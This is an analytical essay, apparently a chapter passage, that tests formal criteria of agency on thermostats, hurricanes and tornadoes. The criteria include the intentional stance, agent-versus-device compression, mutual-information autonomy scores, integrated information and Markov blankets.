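Searle would object to Dennett's fourth step. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. Searle argues that even if some of the symbols came from a robot's camera and others drove its legs, neither the man nor the robot would understand anything. On this view, sensors and limbs connect a system to the world without giving it understanding. Dennett judges the whole system by its behaviour, so the man's ignorance doesn't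 matter to him. Further facts about thermostats wouldn't settle the dispute, because the two disagree about what a belief is.

One can also accept every step up to the fifth but doubt the conclusion. A series without a sharp boundary can still have ends that differ in kind, as a full head of hair differs from a bald head. The argument shows how a thermostat could gradually become something with beliefs, but not that it has any at the start.

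*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and probably no single physiological mechanism accounts for all of this behaviour and nothing else. The animal's desire for food explains all of it together. An ordinary thermostat seems to fail this test, because one mechanism explains all its switching. McCarthy's point about thermostats in general supports the opposite conclusion, since they share a job that many different mechanisms can do. But the same is true of clocks, and few people would say that a clock wants to tell the time.

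### Agents and devices

To apply Dennett's idea to borderline cases, we need a way to measure how much better one stance predicts than another. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) devised one in *Agents and Devices*. They consider a system that receives an input and produces an output at each time step, and compare two kinds of hypothesis about how it produces its outputs. Under a device hypothesis, a rule gives the probability of each possible next output directly from the inputs and outputs so far. Under an agent hypothesis, the system has a goal, which is a function that scores what happens, and it chooses outputs that lead to high scores in its environment.

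There are many possible devices and many possible goals, so Orseau and colleagues take a weighted average over each class. In the general version of the theory, a device d whose description takes L bits has weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves its weight. The devices as a class then give the record the probability

M_d = Σ 2^(−L) × P(outputs | inputs, d).

A similar sum over goals gives M_g for the agents. The two classes start with a probability of one half each, and Bayes' rule gives

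P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

To find M_g, they use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. For each candidate goal, they calculate the best actions at every step and check how often the system took one of them. They allow for mistakes by assuming that the agent picks any other action with probability ε, and they average over the possible values of ε.

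They tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The only goals allowed were reaching one of the balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what lay directly in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible fixed rules. The scores below measure how surprising each path was under each hypothesis, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), so a lower score means a better prediction.

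| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Towards magenta, then off to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

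On the straight path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 nats makes an agent over 900 times as probable as a device. The wasteful route to the blue balloon is also classified as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would have predicted the moves even less well. The path that changes target is classified as an agent's only if the model allows agents to switch goals occasionally. Without that allowance, the agent score rose to 92.14 and a device became the more probable explanation.

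The method gave the random path a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device. But giving each of the four moves a one-in-four chance would have scored 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than both hypotheses. The method has no category for "neither", so a high probability for one class may mean only that the other fit the path even less well.

The result also depends on how the method counts the computation used in planning. Any agent can be rewritten as a device by including a program that works out the best action for a goal, so the goal-based description can never be shorter than the best device description by more than the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time, which would remove the advantage of a device with a built-in planner. But their scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so everything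 might then look like an agent. They suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description to correct this. This is reasonable, but systems close enough to the boundary could switch category if the penalty were a little larger or smaller.

### Two records compressed

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case between device and agent, because "if the temperature is too low, heat" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A stone is better described as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The intentional stance suits the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead, even though that part only reacts to the board, because its goal of winning is simpler to describe than its mechanism, a huge list of numbers.

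We can compare descriptions of a thermostat's behaviour by counting the bits each one takes. Suppose a thermostat without a dead band is set to 20°C, and we record the temperature and the heater's state every minute for a day. Given the temperatures, writing out the heater's states in full takes 1,440 bits. If the threshold comes from a list of 32 temperatures, the device rule takes 7 bits, with 5 to pick out 20°C and 2 to specify what the heater does below the threshold and what it does above. The description in terms of a goal and beliefs also takes 7 bits, with 5 for the goal of 20°C and 2 for the beliefs that the room warms up with the heater on and cools down with it off. Anyone with that goal and those beliefs would heat the room exactly when it was below 20°C.

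Both descriptions take 7 bits and reproduce the record without error, so the probability of "agent" is one half, and a year of readings would not change it. But small changes in how we count bits change the probability a lot. If we treat the thermostat's environment as known and count no bits for beliefs, as in the grid experiments, the goal takes only 5 bits and the probability rises to 80 per cent. If we instead add 10 bits for the ability to plan, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent.

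Adding sensors and controls would change the comparison in the way Dennett's argument suggests. If a heating system responded to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether a window was open, a complete list of its responses would have 1,024 entries. Describing the system by its goal of a comfortable room and a few beliefs about how each fact affects the temperature might take under 100 bits. A device rule could also be short, but probably because it calculated the heat needed to reach the target.

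The winds around a hurricane largely determine where it goes, much as a river carries an eddy along. Suppose a hurricane's track has 20 moves, one every six hours for five days, each in one of eight compass directions. Listing every move takes 60 bits. Suppose also that the rules "go where the surrounding wind blows" and "seek warm water" each take 10 bits to state. If the wind rule gets 18 of the 20 moves right, correcting the two errors takes about 15 bits, for a total of about 25. If the warm-water rule gets only 5 moves right, the corrections take about 58 bits, and the total of 68 is longer than the full list of moves. The wind rule, which describes the hurricane as a device, is shorter by about 43 bits, which corresponds to odds of trillions to one in its favour.

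These figures are invented to show the arithmetic, and we would learn much less about whether a storm seeks warm water if it crossed a uniformly warm sea. But many Atlantic hurricanes do turn north and then north-east over colder water, where they weaken. A storm that sought warm water would turn back, so each such move makes that goal a worse explanation of the storm's path.

A tornado leaves a shorter record. Noting its movement once a minute for ten minutes, with the same eight directions, takes only 30 bits, so a hypothesis that takes more than 30 bits to state can't compress the record. The obvious short hypothesis is that the tornado moves with its parent storm, which is a device rule.

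### Small repertoires and lucky paths

Kenton and colleagues, who define agents by whether they would act differently if their actions had different effects, raise two objections to using compression as the test. One is that a very small set of behaviours can't be compressed further. The thermostat's rule takes a few bits at most, so a description in terms of a goal can hardly be shorter. The test could therefore fail to pick out a real agent with only two possible actions. One might reply that the test gives such a system a probability near one half, which is a fair expression of doubt, but this doesn't settle whether the thermostat is an agent.

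Kenton and colleagues also object that something can pass the test by behaving optimally by accident. This could easily happen in the grid experiments, because the experimenter could enter the triangle's moves by hand. The path to the magenta balloon would look equally goal-directed if someone were steering the triangle or if it ran on rails that happened to lead there.

More varied evidence would help us tell whether the triangle runs on rails. If we moved the balloon and the triangle still went to the old spot, the agent hypothesis would quickly become less probable. Orseau and colleagues show that the initial weights matter less as the record grows. But a long record doesn't help if nothing relevant changes in it, and an observer who only watches can't ensure such a change. Moving the balloon also wouldn't reveal a person steering the triangle, because that person would steer it to the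 new position.

### Reading goals into any system

The hurricane calculation compared only one goal with the steering winds. Giving the storm the goal of going wherever the wind blows would predict its track exactly as well as the device rule and take hardly any more bits to state. The grid experiments avoided this by allowing only the four balloons as goals.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how general this problem is. They assume that we know the system's whole policy, meaning how it would respond to any sequence of inputs, rather than a single record. They then look for an imagined environment, with a signal for success, in which that policy gives the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. If there is one, we can consistently interpret the system as believing that it is in that environment and wanting that success. Every system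 has at least a trivial interpretation of this kind, because any behaviour is optimal in an environment where success is certain whatever the system does.

Requiring the behaviour to be the only optimal one doesn't help much. McGregor and colleagues prove that the policies that are uniquely optimal in some such environment are exactly the deterministic ones, those with no randomness, and give the full proofs in their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). For any deterministic system, we can imagine a world in which it has no chance of success unless it does exactly what it does. A thermostat therefore meets the requirement, and so does a simplified hurricane that always moves with the wind. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents from behaviour, and they cite *Agents and Devices* as an approach that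 would have to overcome it.

The simplest reply is that these readings are as contrived as the lectern's. We have to know what the system does before we can build its imaginary world, so that world gives us no new predictions. McGregor and colleagues largely agree. Their framework shows which beliefs and goals are consistent with a policy, but it can't yet rank them, and they suspect that considering limits on memory and other resources would solve this. The weights in *Agents and Devices* do provide a ranking, but they don't exclude short, contrived goals such as going with the wind unless we limit the goals in advance.

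Even a natural-looking reading may not be unique. We can describe a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees and believing that the heater warms it. We can also describe it as wanting the room as far from 20 degrees as possible and believing that the heater cools it. Both descriptions are equally short, and both predict that it turns the heater on below 20 degrees and off above. McCarthy expected that systems of practical interest would rarely have radically different readings that were equally good. He compared finding a reading to breaking a cipher, where two solutions turn up only if the message is very short. A thermostat does so little that its behaviour is like a very short message. Dennett's rule that we should mostly attribute true beliefs would exclude the second reading, but applying it requires comparing beliefs with the real environment, which McGregor and colleagues deliberately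 leave out.

An alternative is to look inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a model of the system's internal states and a decision problem in which some facts are hidden. They then check whether the states can stand for beliefs about the hidden facts, and whether the system acts optimally given those beliefs and its goal. Unlike Dennett's approach, this tests consistency rather than comparing how well two stances predict behaviour. An earlier study by Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) looked at beliefs alone and required them to change over time according to Bayes' rule. McGregor and colleagues describe the conditions for such an interpretation as fairly weak, and say that a system with one interpretation also has others.

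Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, argue that predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires doesn't reveal the mechanism that causes it, and that whether a system counts as an agent may depend on how demanding the observer's notion of agency is. They want a model in which a higher level of the system follows its own laws and sets targets for the level below. This is a serious objection to Dennett, who thinks that predictive success is all there is to belief. It is a weaker objection to McGregor and colleagues, who claim only to describe what it is for a system to behave as if it were an agent, and leave open whether a thermostat lacks something that a true agent needs.

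Ohmura and colleagues also hold that a target such as 20 degrees can't be a system's own, because a scale of absolute values depends on social agreement. That would exclude the thermostat, but the reason is doubtful. Although people agreed on the numbers on the dial, the temperature at which the switch closes depends on the device's construction and the dial's position, and it would be the same if nobody had invented a scale.

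## Individuality and autonomy measured by information

An agent's next action depends partly on the agent itself. Two dogs that hear the same whistle may behave differently because only one is hungry, whereas if two similar stones roll differently, we look for a difference in the slope. This suggests a criterion based on how far a system's present state, rather than its surroundings, determines its next state, with no reference to goals or beliefs. Several researchers have measured this with mutual information and called it autonomy or individuality.

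### Two scores for self-prediction

Write S for a system's present state, S′ for its state one step later, and E for the present state of its environment. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed two measures, which we can call the plain score and the conditional score:

- The plain score, I(S′;S), is the number of bits that the system's present state gives about its next one.
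- The conditional score, I(S′;S|E), is the number of bits it still gives to someone who already knows the environment.

They recommend the conditional score when the system cannot influence its environment and the two do not interact synergistically, that is, do not jointly determine an outcome that neither predicts well alone. They recommend the plain score when the system fully controls its environment, presumably because the system then produces any regularity in the environment.

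Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, used the same measures to look for biological individuals without assuming that individuals reproduce or have membranes. They imagine visitors to another planet who want to pick out the individuals there while knowing very little about the local life. Their proposal is that an individual carries information from its past into its future. The two scores are connected by the equation

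I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E),

in which each side is the total information that the system and its environment together give about the system's next state. The term I(S′;E|S) is what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system. If it is zero, the system is informationally closed. The environment may still act on a closed system, as long as the system's own state already predicts the effect.

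Rearranging the equation gives the difference between the scores:

I(S′;S) − I(S′;S|E) = I(S′;E) − I(S′;E|S).

The difference is positive if the system and the environment carry largely the same information about what comes next, and negative if the two are informative mainly in combination. In 2014, Krakauer and colleagues expected organisms to have a high conditional score and colonies a large positive difference. In the 2020 version, which has the same title, they associate organisms with the plain score and colonies with the conditional one. The formulas stayed the same, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which score marks an organism.

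### The thermostat's half bit

Suppose a room is cold at a quarter of readings, middling at half and hot at a quarter. The middling readings fall inside the thermostat's dead band, where the switch keeps its position. Assume for now that the switch is on half the time and that its position is independent of the temperature.

If the reading is cold or hot, someone who knows it can predict the switch's next position without knowing its present one. If the reading is middling, the present position provides the whole answer, which is one bit. The conditional score is therefore

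I(S′;S|E) = ¼ × 0 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.5 bits.

Someone who doesn't know the temperature can predict only that the switch has a three in four chance of staying as it is. This leaves 0.81 of the original one bit of uncertainty, so the plain score is about 0.19 bits and the difference is about −0.31. Without a dead band, the reading alone would set the switch and both scores would be zero. Bertschinger (2009), in a research report also called *Autonomy*, found a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems. The thermostat fits this pattern because its entire score comes from its one bit of memory.

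In a real house, the switch and the temperature are not independent, because the heater warms the room. The room becomes hot only after the heater has been on, and cold only after it has been off. Suppose the heater alternates between two readings on and two readings off. Cold, middling and hot readings are as common as before, and the conditional score is still 0.5 bits. But the plain score drops to zero, because a heater that is on now is equally likely to be on or off at the next reading.

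If we read the same thermostat five times as often, each run of the heater covers ten readings. The plain score rises to 0.53 bits and the conditional score to 0.9, although the thermostat has not changed. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of time scale is critical, and hope that the search for individuals will itself show which scale to use.

Bertschinger and colleagues also condition on the environment's history, which greatly lowers a thermostat's score. In the example with random temperatures, someone who knows the last k readings is uncertain about the switch only if all of them were middling. The conditional score is therefore 1/2ᵏ bits, which is under a thousandth of a bit after ten readings. In the working loop with runs of ten readings, the score is exactly zero once the history covers a full run. The switch's position only records whether the room was last hot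 or last cold, so someone with a complete temperature log learns nothing by looking at the switch. By contrast, seeds of two different species would grow differently even in the same soil and weather.

This is a principled reason to deny autonomy to the thermostat, because it applies to any device that only records its input. But it depends on leaving the dial out of S. A dial with 32 equally likely settings that hardly ever moves would add nearly five bits to the score in the random case, because we can't infer its position from random readings. To remove those bits, we would have to count the householder as part of the environment and include every turn of the dial in the environment's history.

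### Storms that predict themselves

Suppose S is a hurricane's wind speed and E is the condition of the sea and air, which sets the storm's maximum wind, Vmax. The wind usually changes little in an hour, so its present speed is a good guide to its speed an hour later, even for someone who knows the exact condition of the sea and air. Over such short intervals, both scores should be high.

The conditional score should fall over longer intervals. Storms over the same sea approach the same Vmax, so their earlier winds matter less over time. The plain score can still stay high, because a strong storm is evidence of a warm sea, which usually stays warm for a while.

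Krakauer and colleagues produced this second pattern in a simulation of two units, each with two possible states, one representing a system and the other its environment. The plain score was high and the conditional score low when the environment had a memory and the system responded strongly to the environment. At their memory setting, the environment keeps its state about 98 per cent of the time, so a system that only copied it would have a plain score of about 0.87 bits and a conditional score of zero. They interpret the pattern as the system adapting to its environment. But a puddle that freezes in cold spells and thaws in warm ones would also show it, and so might a hurricane over a slowly changing sea, which makes the hurricane look, by this standard, more like a well-adapted organism than the thermostat does.

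Krakauer and colleagues don't classify vortices as organisms, however. They expect environmental determination, I(S′;E|S), to identify vortices, such as those produced by temperature gradients in a fluid. This measure suits a hurricane better over long intervals than over short ones, when the present wind already predicts most of the future wind and the state of the sea adds little information. It also doesn't distinguish vortices from thermostats, because the thermostat with random temperatures has 0.81 bits of environmental determination, more than either of its other scores.

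A tornado's rotation should predict itself well from one second to the next. Over several minutes it depends mainly on the parent storm, so the conditional score should be low. These judgements assume that we have already separated the tornado from the mesocyclone, and the scores can't do that for us. If we enlarge a system S by adding a part D, the plain score becomes

I(S′;S) + I(D′;S|S′) + I(S′,D′;D|S).

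Neither of the added terms can be negative, so including the mesocyclone, or even the whole sky, never lowers the score. The same is true of the conditional score. Krakauer and colleagues therefore say that finding exact boundaries would require a penalty for size. There are also many candidates to consider. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is over a million for 20 variables.

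Researchers have begun to apply these measures to living things. *Community First Theory* reports on cells of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, and treats each cell's siblings as its environment. Early on, 97 per cent of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. By the middle phase, as communities of eight cells consolidated, 27 per cent had become informationally closed, and some of the coupling returned before the next division. It seems more likely that closure measures how much a cell's siblings reveal about its future than that it makes the cell an agent, because otherwise a cell could become an agent and stop being one between two divisions.

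### Self-prediction without action

Neither score contains E′, the environment's next state. A system can therefore have the highest possible score without affecting anything outside itself. The table compares the thermostat with some even less likely agents. The lamp has a button that switches it between on and off, and someone presses the button at half of the steps, at random. The clock is in a windowless room, and we look at its hour hand once an hour.

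| System | Plain score (bits) | Conditional score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, random temperatures | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Thermostat, working loop with runs of ten readings | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Unit that copies a slowly changing environment | 0.87 | 0 |
| Lamp with a push button | 0 | 1 |
| Clock | 3.58 | 3.58 |

The clock has the highest scores because its hand has twelve positions and each determines the next. Krakauer and colleagues would not call it adaptive, since they say a system completely insensitive to its environment is neither an organism nor a colony. But sensitivity to the environment doesn't help much in identifying agents, because the lamp responds to every press of its button and has a higher conditional score than the thermostat.

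They add that individuals need some error-correcting mechanism, such as homeostasis, which monitors internal states and keeps deviations small. They say this self-preservation lets us distinguish biological phenomena from merely physical ones. This requirement would exclude hurricanes and tornados, which have no such mechanism. The thermostat does monitor and correct a temperature, and if we count the room as part of the system, that temperature is an internal state. To exclude the thermostat, we would have to require that the system preserve itself, which neither score measures. The scores also don't separate information that helps a system survive from information that makes no difference to its survival.

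This is a problem mainly if we treat a high score as evidence that something acts. It matters less if the aim is only to find individuals, and in 2020 Krakauer and colleagues welcomed the prospect of detecting vortices as possible forerunners of adaptive organisation.

### Different futures in the same surroundings

In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) define actions by comparing different histories that a world's laws allow. They take this approach because, in a world whose laws fix everything that happens, or at least its probability, nothing can cause anything that the laws don't already provide for.

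Their world is a set of variables that change in discrete steps, like the cells of a grid that turn on and off by fixed rules. An entity is a pattern of values spread over space and time. Entity x performs an action at time t if another possible history contains an entity y such that:

- x and y occupy the same variables at time t;
- everything outside them is the same in both histories at time t;
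- x and y differ at time t + 1.

An observer in the surroundings would be in the same state in both histories, so it could not predict which of the two futures would follow. Biehl and Polani think this captures part of our ordinary idea of action, since we don't call a well-understood and predictable event such as a sunrise an action. They don't require actions to serve a purpose. They also prove that, when the agent and environment are two interacting processes, an entity has actions exactly when its environment does not wholly determine it, which is what the conditional score measures.

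A thermostat with a dead band acts by this definition, because when the room temperature is within the band, the switch could next be either on or off. A thermostat without one never acts. Biehl and Polani mention a stricter version, in which the surroundings must also match over several earlier steps. The thermostat would then act only when the temperature had stayed within the band throughout those steps.

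Hurricanes and tornadoes meet the definition more easily. Two hurricanes could have identical seas and air around them but different eyewalls, and an hour later they would still differ. The same is true of two marbles at the same place in identical bowls, one moving left and the other right. The definition thus includes nearly anything with an internal state that affects its future. Biehl and Polani accept that completely random events would also qualify, and they rely on the choice of entities, or on a later account of goals, to exclude them.

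*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) proposes a way to choose the entities. A pattern is an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable, however we divide it. Half an animal is much rarer than a whole one, so finding the front half makes the back half likely. A hurricane's low central pressure and its ring of strong winds also make each other more probable. Biehl notes that soap bubbles qualify as entities and concludes that not every entity is an agent. Unlike other entities, agents perceive and pursue goals, but the thesis doesn't define the pursuit of goals.

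### Borders found by cutting connections

All these scores measure correlations between states, which can arise on either side of a boundary. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia (2018), in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, argue that such measures therefore can't show where an autonomous system ends. One alternative is to look for a Markov blanket, a set of variables given which the inside is statistically independent of the outside. Another is to interfere with the connections between parts, as integrated information theory, originally a theory of consciousness, does.

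In outline, we calculate the integrated information, Φ, of a group of parts by first working out how its current state constrains its past and future. We then divide the group in two, replace the signals from one side to the other with random noise, and measure how much the constraints change. Φ is the smallest change across all possible divisions. If some division makes no difference, Φ is zero and the group is not a single whole. The system's causal border runs around the group with the largest Φ.

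Larissa Albantakis and her collaborators have used this theory to develop an account of agency in which an agent must define and maintain its own causal borders, and its actions must have causes within those borders. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis and colleagues (2020) argue that agency calls for a quantitative account of causation that does not reduce everything to the smallest elements.

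Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, tested the requirement about borders on a model of the network that controls the cell cycle. The full network was integrated, and its border remained stable across different states. A simplified "backbone" network had a Φ of zero, and the borders around its parts shifted from state to state. They concluded that the full network could count as causally autonomous but the backbone could not. It is still unknown whether a real cell's membrane would fall inside such a border.

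Inside a thermostat's box, the sensor affects the switch, but the switch affects the sensor only through the heater and the room. Since no signals pass from switch to sensor inside the box, blocking that direction changes nothing, and Φ for the box is zero. Any cut through the full loop of sensor, switch, heater and room would block a signal, so a border drawn by this criterion has to include the room. This rules out the thermostat on the wall, as it would any one-way chain of parts. But adding a tiny heating element that warmed the sensor whenever the switch was on would remove this reason by sending a signal back inside the box, and few people would think that it turned the thermostat into an agent.

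### Causes traced backwards

In *When is an action caused from within*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) studied the requirement about actions using simulated agents, or "animats". Each animat moved left or right along the bottom of a grid, catching falling blocks of some sizes and avoiding others. Its brain had up to eight on-off units: two sensors, two motors and four hidden units between them. Fifty populations evolved for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions. In the baseline condition, animats had to catch blocks of width 1 and avoid blocks of width 3. In the second, they had the same task but only one sensor. In the third, they had two sensors but had to sort blocks of four sizes.

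The one-sensor task was the hardest. Only 11 of its 50 populations produced animats that succeeded in at least 80 per cent of trials, compared with 49 in the baseline condition and 48 with four sizes. Juel and colleagues then calculated which units had caused each movement, and how strongly. In one example, a motor was off because one sensor and one hidden unit had both been on a step earlier.

Juel and colleagues had expected hidden units to matter more in both harder conditions. The movements of successful one-sensor animats did depend more on hidden units and less on sensors. With four sizes of block, the immediate causes of movement included more units than in the baseline condition, but the contribution of hidden units was weaker. The researchers therefore also traced the causes of those causes, up to 15 steps back or until only sensors were left. This longer analysis distinguished both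 harder conditions from the baseline.

We can trace a thermostat's behaviour in the same way. When the heater stays on in a room at a middling temperature, the immediate cause is the position of the switch. The cause of that position is the switch's position a step earlier, and so on back to the last cold reading, where the chain ends at the sensor. A search limited to 15 steps might stop before it reaches that reading and make the causes look internal. A long enough search traces the thermostat's actions to causes outside it, as its conditional score suggested once we knew the room's full history.

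A hurricane has no sensors or motors, so we would have to decide which parts of the air to treat as its inputs and outputs. If we count all the air in the storm as internal, most of the causes of its wind over the next hour are inside it. To rule it out as an agent, we would then have to show that it has no causal border of its own.

### Borders that move

The full version of integrated information theory requires too much computation to be practical for large systems, let alone storms. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018) simplified it in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* so that they could apply it to infinitely large networks. They found that integrated information per unit falls to zero as a network grows, except near a critical point, where small changes have very large effects.

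In one model, the agent's parts influence one another with strength a, and the agent and its environment influence each other with strength c. The critical point is where a + c² = 2. Near it, the agent's integrated information is proportional to a, and that of the agent and environment together is proportional to c². The agent is therefore the more integrated unit only if c is less than 1. If c is greater than 1, the border of the most integrated unit also encloses the environment.

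A hurricane depends so heavily on the sea that the most integrated unit might well be the storm and the sea together. That would be a reason to deny that the storm alone is an agent, but the argument relies on an analogy with a very idealised model, and it would also apply to an animal closely engaged with its surroundings.

Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia turn this last point into a definition of agency. Their model links a sensor, a motor and an environment in a loop, like a thermostat and its room, and adds a connection from the motor back to the sensor. When that connection is weak, the most integrated unit is the whole loop. When it is strong, the most integrated unit is the sensor and motor, which then hardly respond to the environment. At an intermediate strength of about 1.1, the border of the most integrated unit moves back and forth as the state of the system changes. They propose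 that an agent is a system whose border moves in this way, as it connects with its surroundings and disconnects from them. If Δ is the Φ of the sensor and motor minus the Φ of the whole loop, their measure is the average absolute value of Δ minus the absolute value of its average. It is zero if the same unit is always the more integrated.

They then evolved agents to stay in whichever of two squares was lit, as the light occasionally switched sides. For most strengths of coupling to the environment, most of the 20 best agents had a score of zero. The main exception was a strength of about 1, where they suspect the task was possible but not easy. So a system can follow the light as well as any other and still not count as an agent by this measure. The measure could also give false positives. If a hurricane passed over alternating patches of warm and cold water, the most integrated unit might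 switch between the storm alone and the storm with the sea. The score would then be positive, even though the water, not the storm, had moved the unit's border.

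## Markov blankets and inference about the outside

Integrated information theory finds a system's border by cutting connections. A Markov blanket is a border that we can look for without disturbing anything. Write μ for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the variables in the blanket. The inside and the outside must be statistically independent once we know b, so that

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b),

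which holds exactly when the conditional mutual information between inside and outside, given the blanket, is zero. In the thermostat with an indicator lamp, for example, the switch is a blanket between the lamp and the heater.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston based the free energy principle, a very general theory of things that persist, on this idea. The theory holds that the internal states of such a thing behave as if they were inferring what is outside. Kirchhoff, Friston and others have suggested that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as at least a rudimentary agent.

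### From a blanket to a belief

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not influence directly, and active states, which the outside does not influence directly. In a cell, the sensory states are those of the membrane's surface, and the active states are those of the protein filaments beneath it. The inside and the outside can affect each other only through the blanket.

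In outline, the argument from a blanket to inference has six steps:

1. A thing that persists keeps returning to a limited range of states, so some of its states are probable and others improbable. The surprisal of a state, −log p, is high when the state is improbable.
2. For each state of the blanket, there is a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states.
3. If each of these internal states goes with only one such distribution, we can treat the internal state as standing for the distribution, and call the distribution a belief about the outside.
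4. Random disturbances push the thing towards improbable states. If it persists anyway, its own dynamics must on average carry it back towards probable ones, which lowers surprisal.
5. Statisticians often do approximate Bayesian inference by minimising a quantity called variational free energy, F = −log p(b) + D. Here D measures the mismatch between a belief and the true distribution over external states given the blanket. It is never negative, and it is zero when the belief is exact.
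6. With an exact belief, lowering surprisal and lowering F are the same thing. The internal states therefore change as if they were inferring the external ones, and the active states as if they were making the sensory states match what the belief predicts.

Suppose an electronic thermostat's sensor reads "cold" 20 per cent of the time, and a window is open during 90 per cent of those readings. The controller has one state for cold and another for warm. Its cold state then stands for a 90 per cent probability that the window is open, although nobody programmed that number into the device. A cold reading has a surprisal of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and with the 90 per cent belief the free energy F is also 2.32 bits. If we took the cold state to mean a 50 per cent probability, the mismatch would add 0.74 bits and F would be 3.06 bits.

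In this example, we read the belief off the frequencies. Friston and his co-authors say that we can observe only the blanket, never the internal states directly, so we can say only that the inside looks "as if" it were inferring. They also note a parallel with the complete class theorem, by which any behaviour is optimal given some prior beliefs and preferences. This raises the same difficulty as McGregor and colleagues' result about policies, because we learn little about a system from an interpretation that is always available.

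### Pebbles and pendulums

The argument has no premise about life, and *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) shows how easily it extends to a pebble. The pebble's minerals are the internal states, and the pressure and temperature at its surface are the sensory states. Its active states are its effects on its surroundings, such as the heat it gives off after a sunny day. If anything that lasts has a Markov blanket, and anything with a Markov blanket looks as if it makes inferences about its surroundings, then a pebble also looks as if it makes them.

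Two pendulum clocks on a shared beam also fit this description. Each clock moves the beam slightly, the beam moves the other clock, and the pendulums come to swing in a fixed relation. If we treat the beam's motion as the blanket, each pendulum looks as if it were inferring the other's position.

One reply is that the theory concerns only systems in a non-equilibrium steady state, which stay as they are only by exchanging energy or matter with their surroundings. This excludes pebbles, which need no such exchange. Van Es and Kirchhoff accept this but point out that non-living systems can be in such states too. A hurricane is an obvious candidate, since it dissipates without heat from the sea. A thermostat is excluded, because it remains a thermostat even when it is stored unused. Organisms meet the condition only approximately, because they grow and age.

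### Where the blanket would go

Here is one natural way to assign the variables in the three systems.

| System | Internal | Sensory | Active | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat and heater | Controller's memory | Temperature of the air at the sensor | Heater | Walls, windows, weather |
| Hurricane | Warmth and pressure of the core | Heat and moisture of the air flowing in | Winds | Sea and surrounding atmosphere |
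| Tornado | Rotation and pressure of the core | Spinning air drawn from the storm | Winds at the ground | Ground and parent storm |

The thermostat's row works only if the device has a controller. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a contact. The strip is sensory and the contact is active, which leaves no internal state. Friston and his co-authors require at least one, so this thermostat fails, though only because it is so simple. A thermostat whose controller has a memory passes. The dial must also count as sensory, since otherwise the householder would bypass the blanket by changing the set point directly.

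The hurricane's row doesn't work as it stands. The winds can't be sensory states, because the low pressure at the centre drives them, and they can't be active states, because the sea slows them by friction. The eyewall also fails as a blanket, because it surrounds the eye only at the sides, leaving the air at the bottom of the eye in contact with the sea.

Van Es and Kirchhoff mention a way round this for the pebble. We call the outermost layer of molecules sensory, the next layer active and everything further in internal, so the active layer affects the outside only through the sensory layer. We can do the same with a hurricane by drawing two nested shells of air around it, provided that air affects only neighbouring air and we ignore radiation. But this works equally well for a cubic kilometre of calm sky, or for half a hurricane and some of the clear air beside it. A blanket of this kind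 shows that influences are local, but doesn't identify the storm as a distinct object.

A tornado has the same problem, and its top is also hard to bound. Its rotating air continues upward into the parent storm, so the shells have to cut across the column at some height, and the air is nearly the same above and below the cut. The El Reno tornado's edge is disputed, and shells around the narrow vortex or around the whole mesocyclone would work equally well.

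### Candle flames and cell membranes

Friston has tried to exclude at least some dissipative structures. He repeatedly contrasts a cell with a candle flame. The cell's membrane is his standard example of a blanket, but he says a flame can't have one because its particles are in constant flux. If that is right, a hurricane shouldn't have a blanket either. Air rising through the eyewall at 5 metres per second would cover the 12 kilometres to the outflow in 40 minutes, so the eyewall's air would be replaced about 180 times in a storm that lasts five days.

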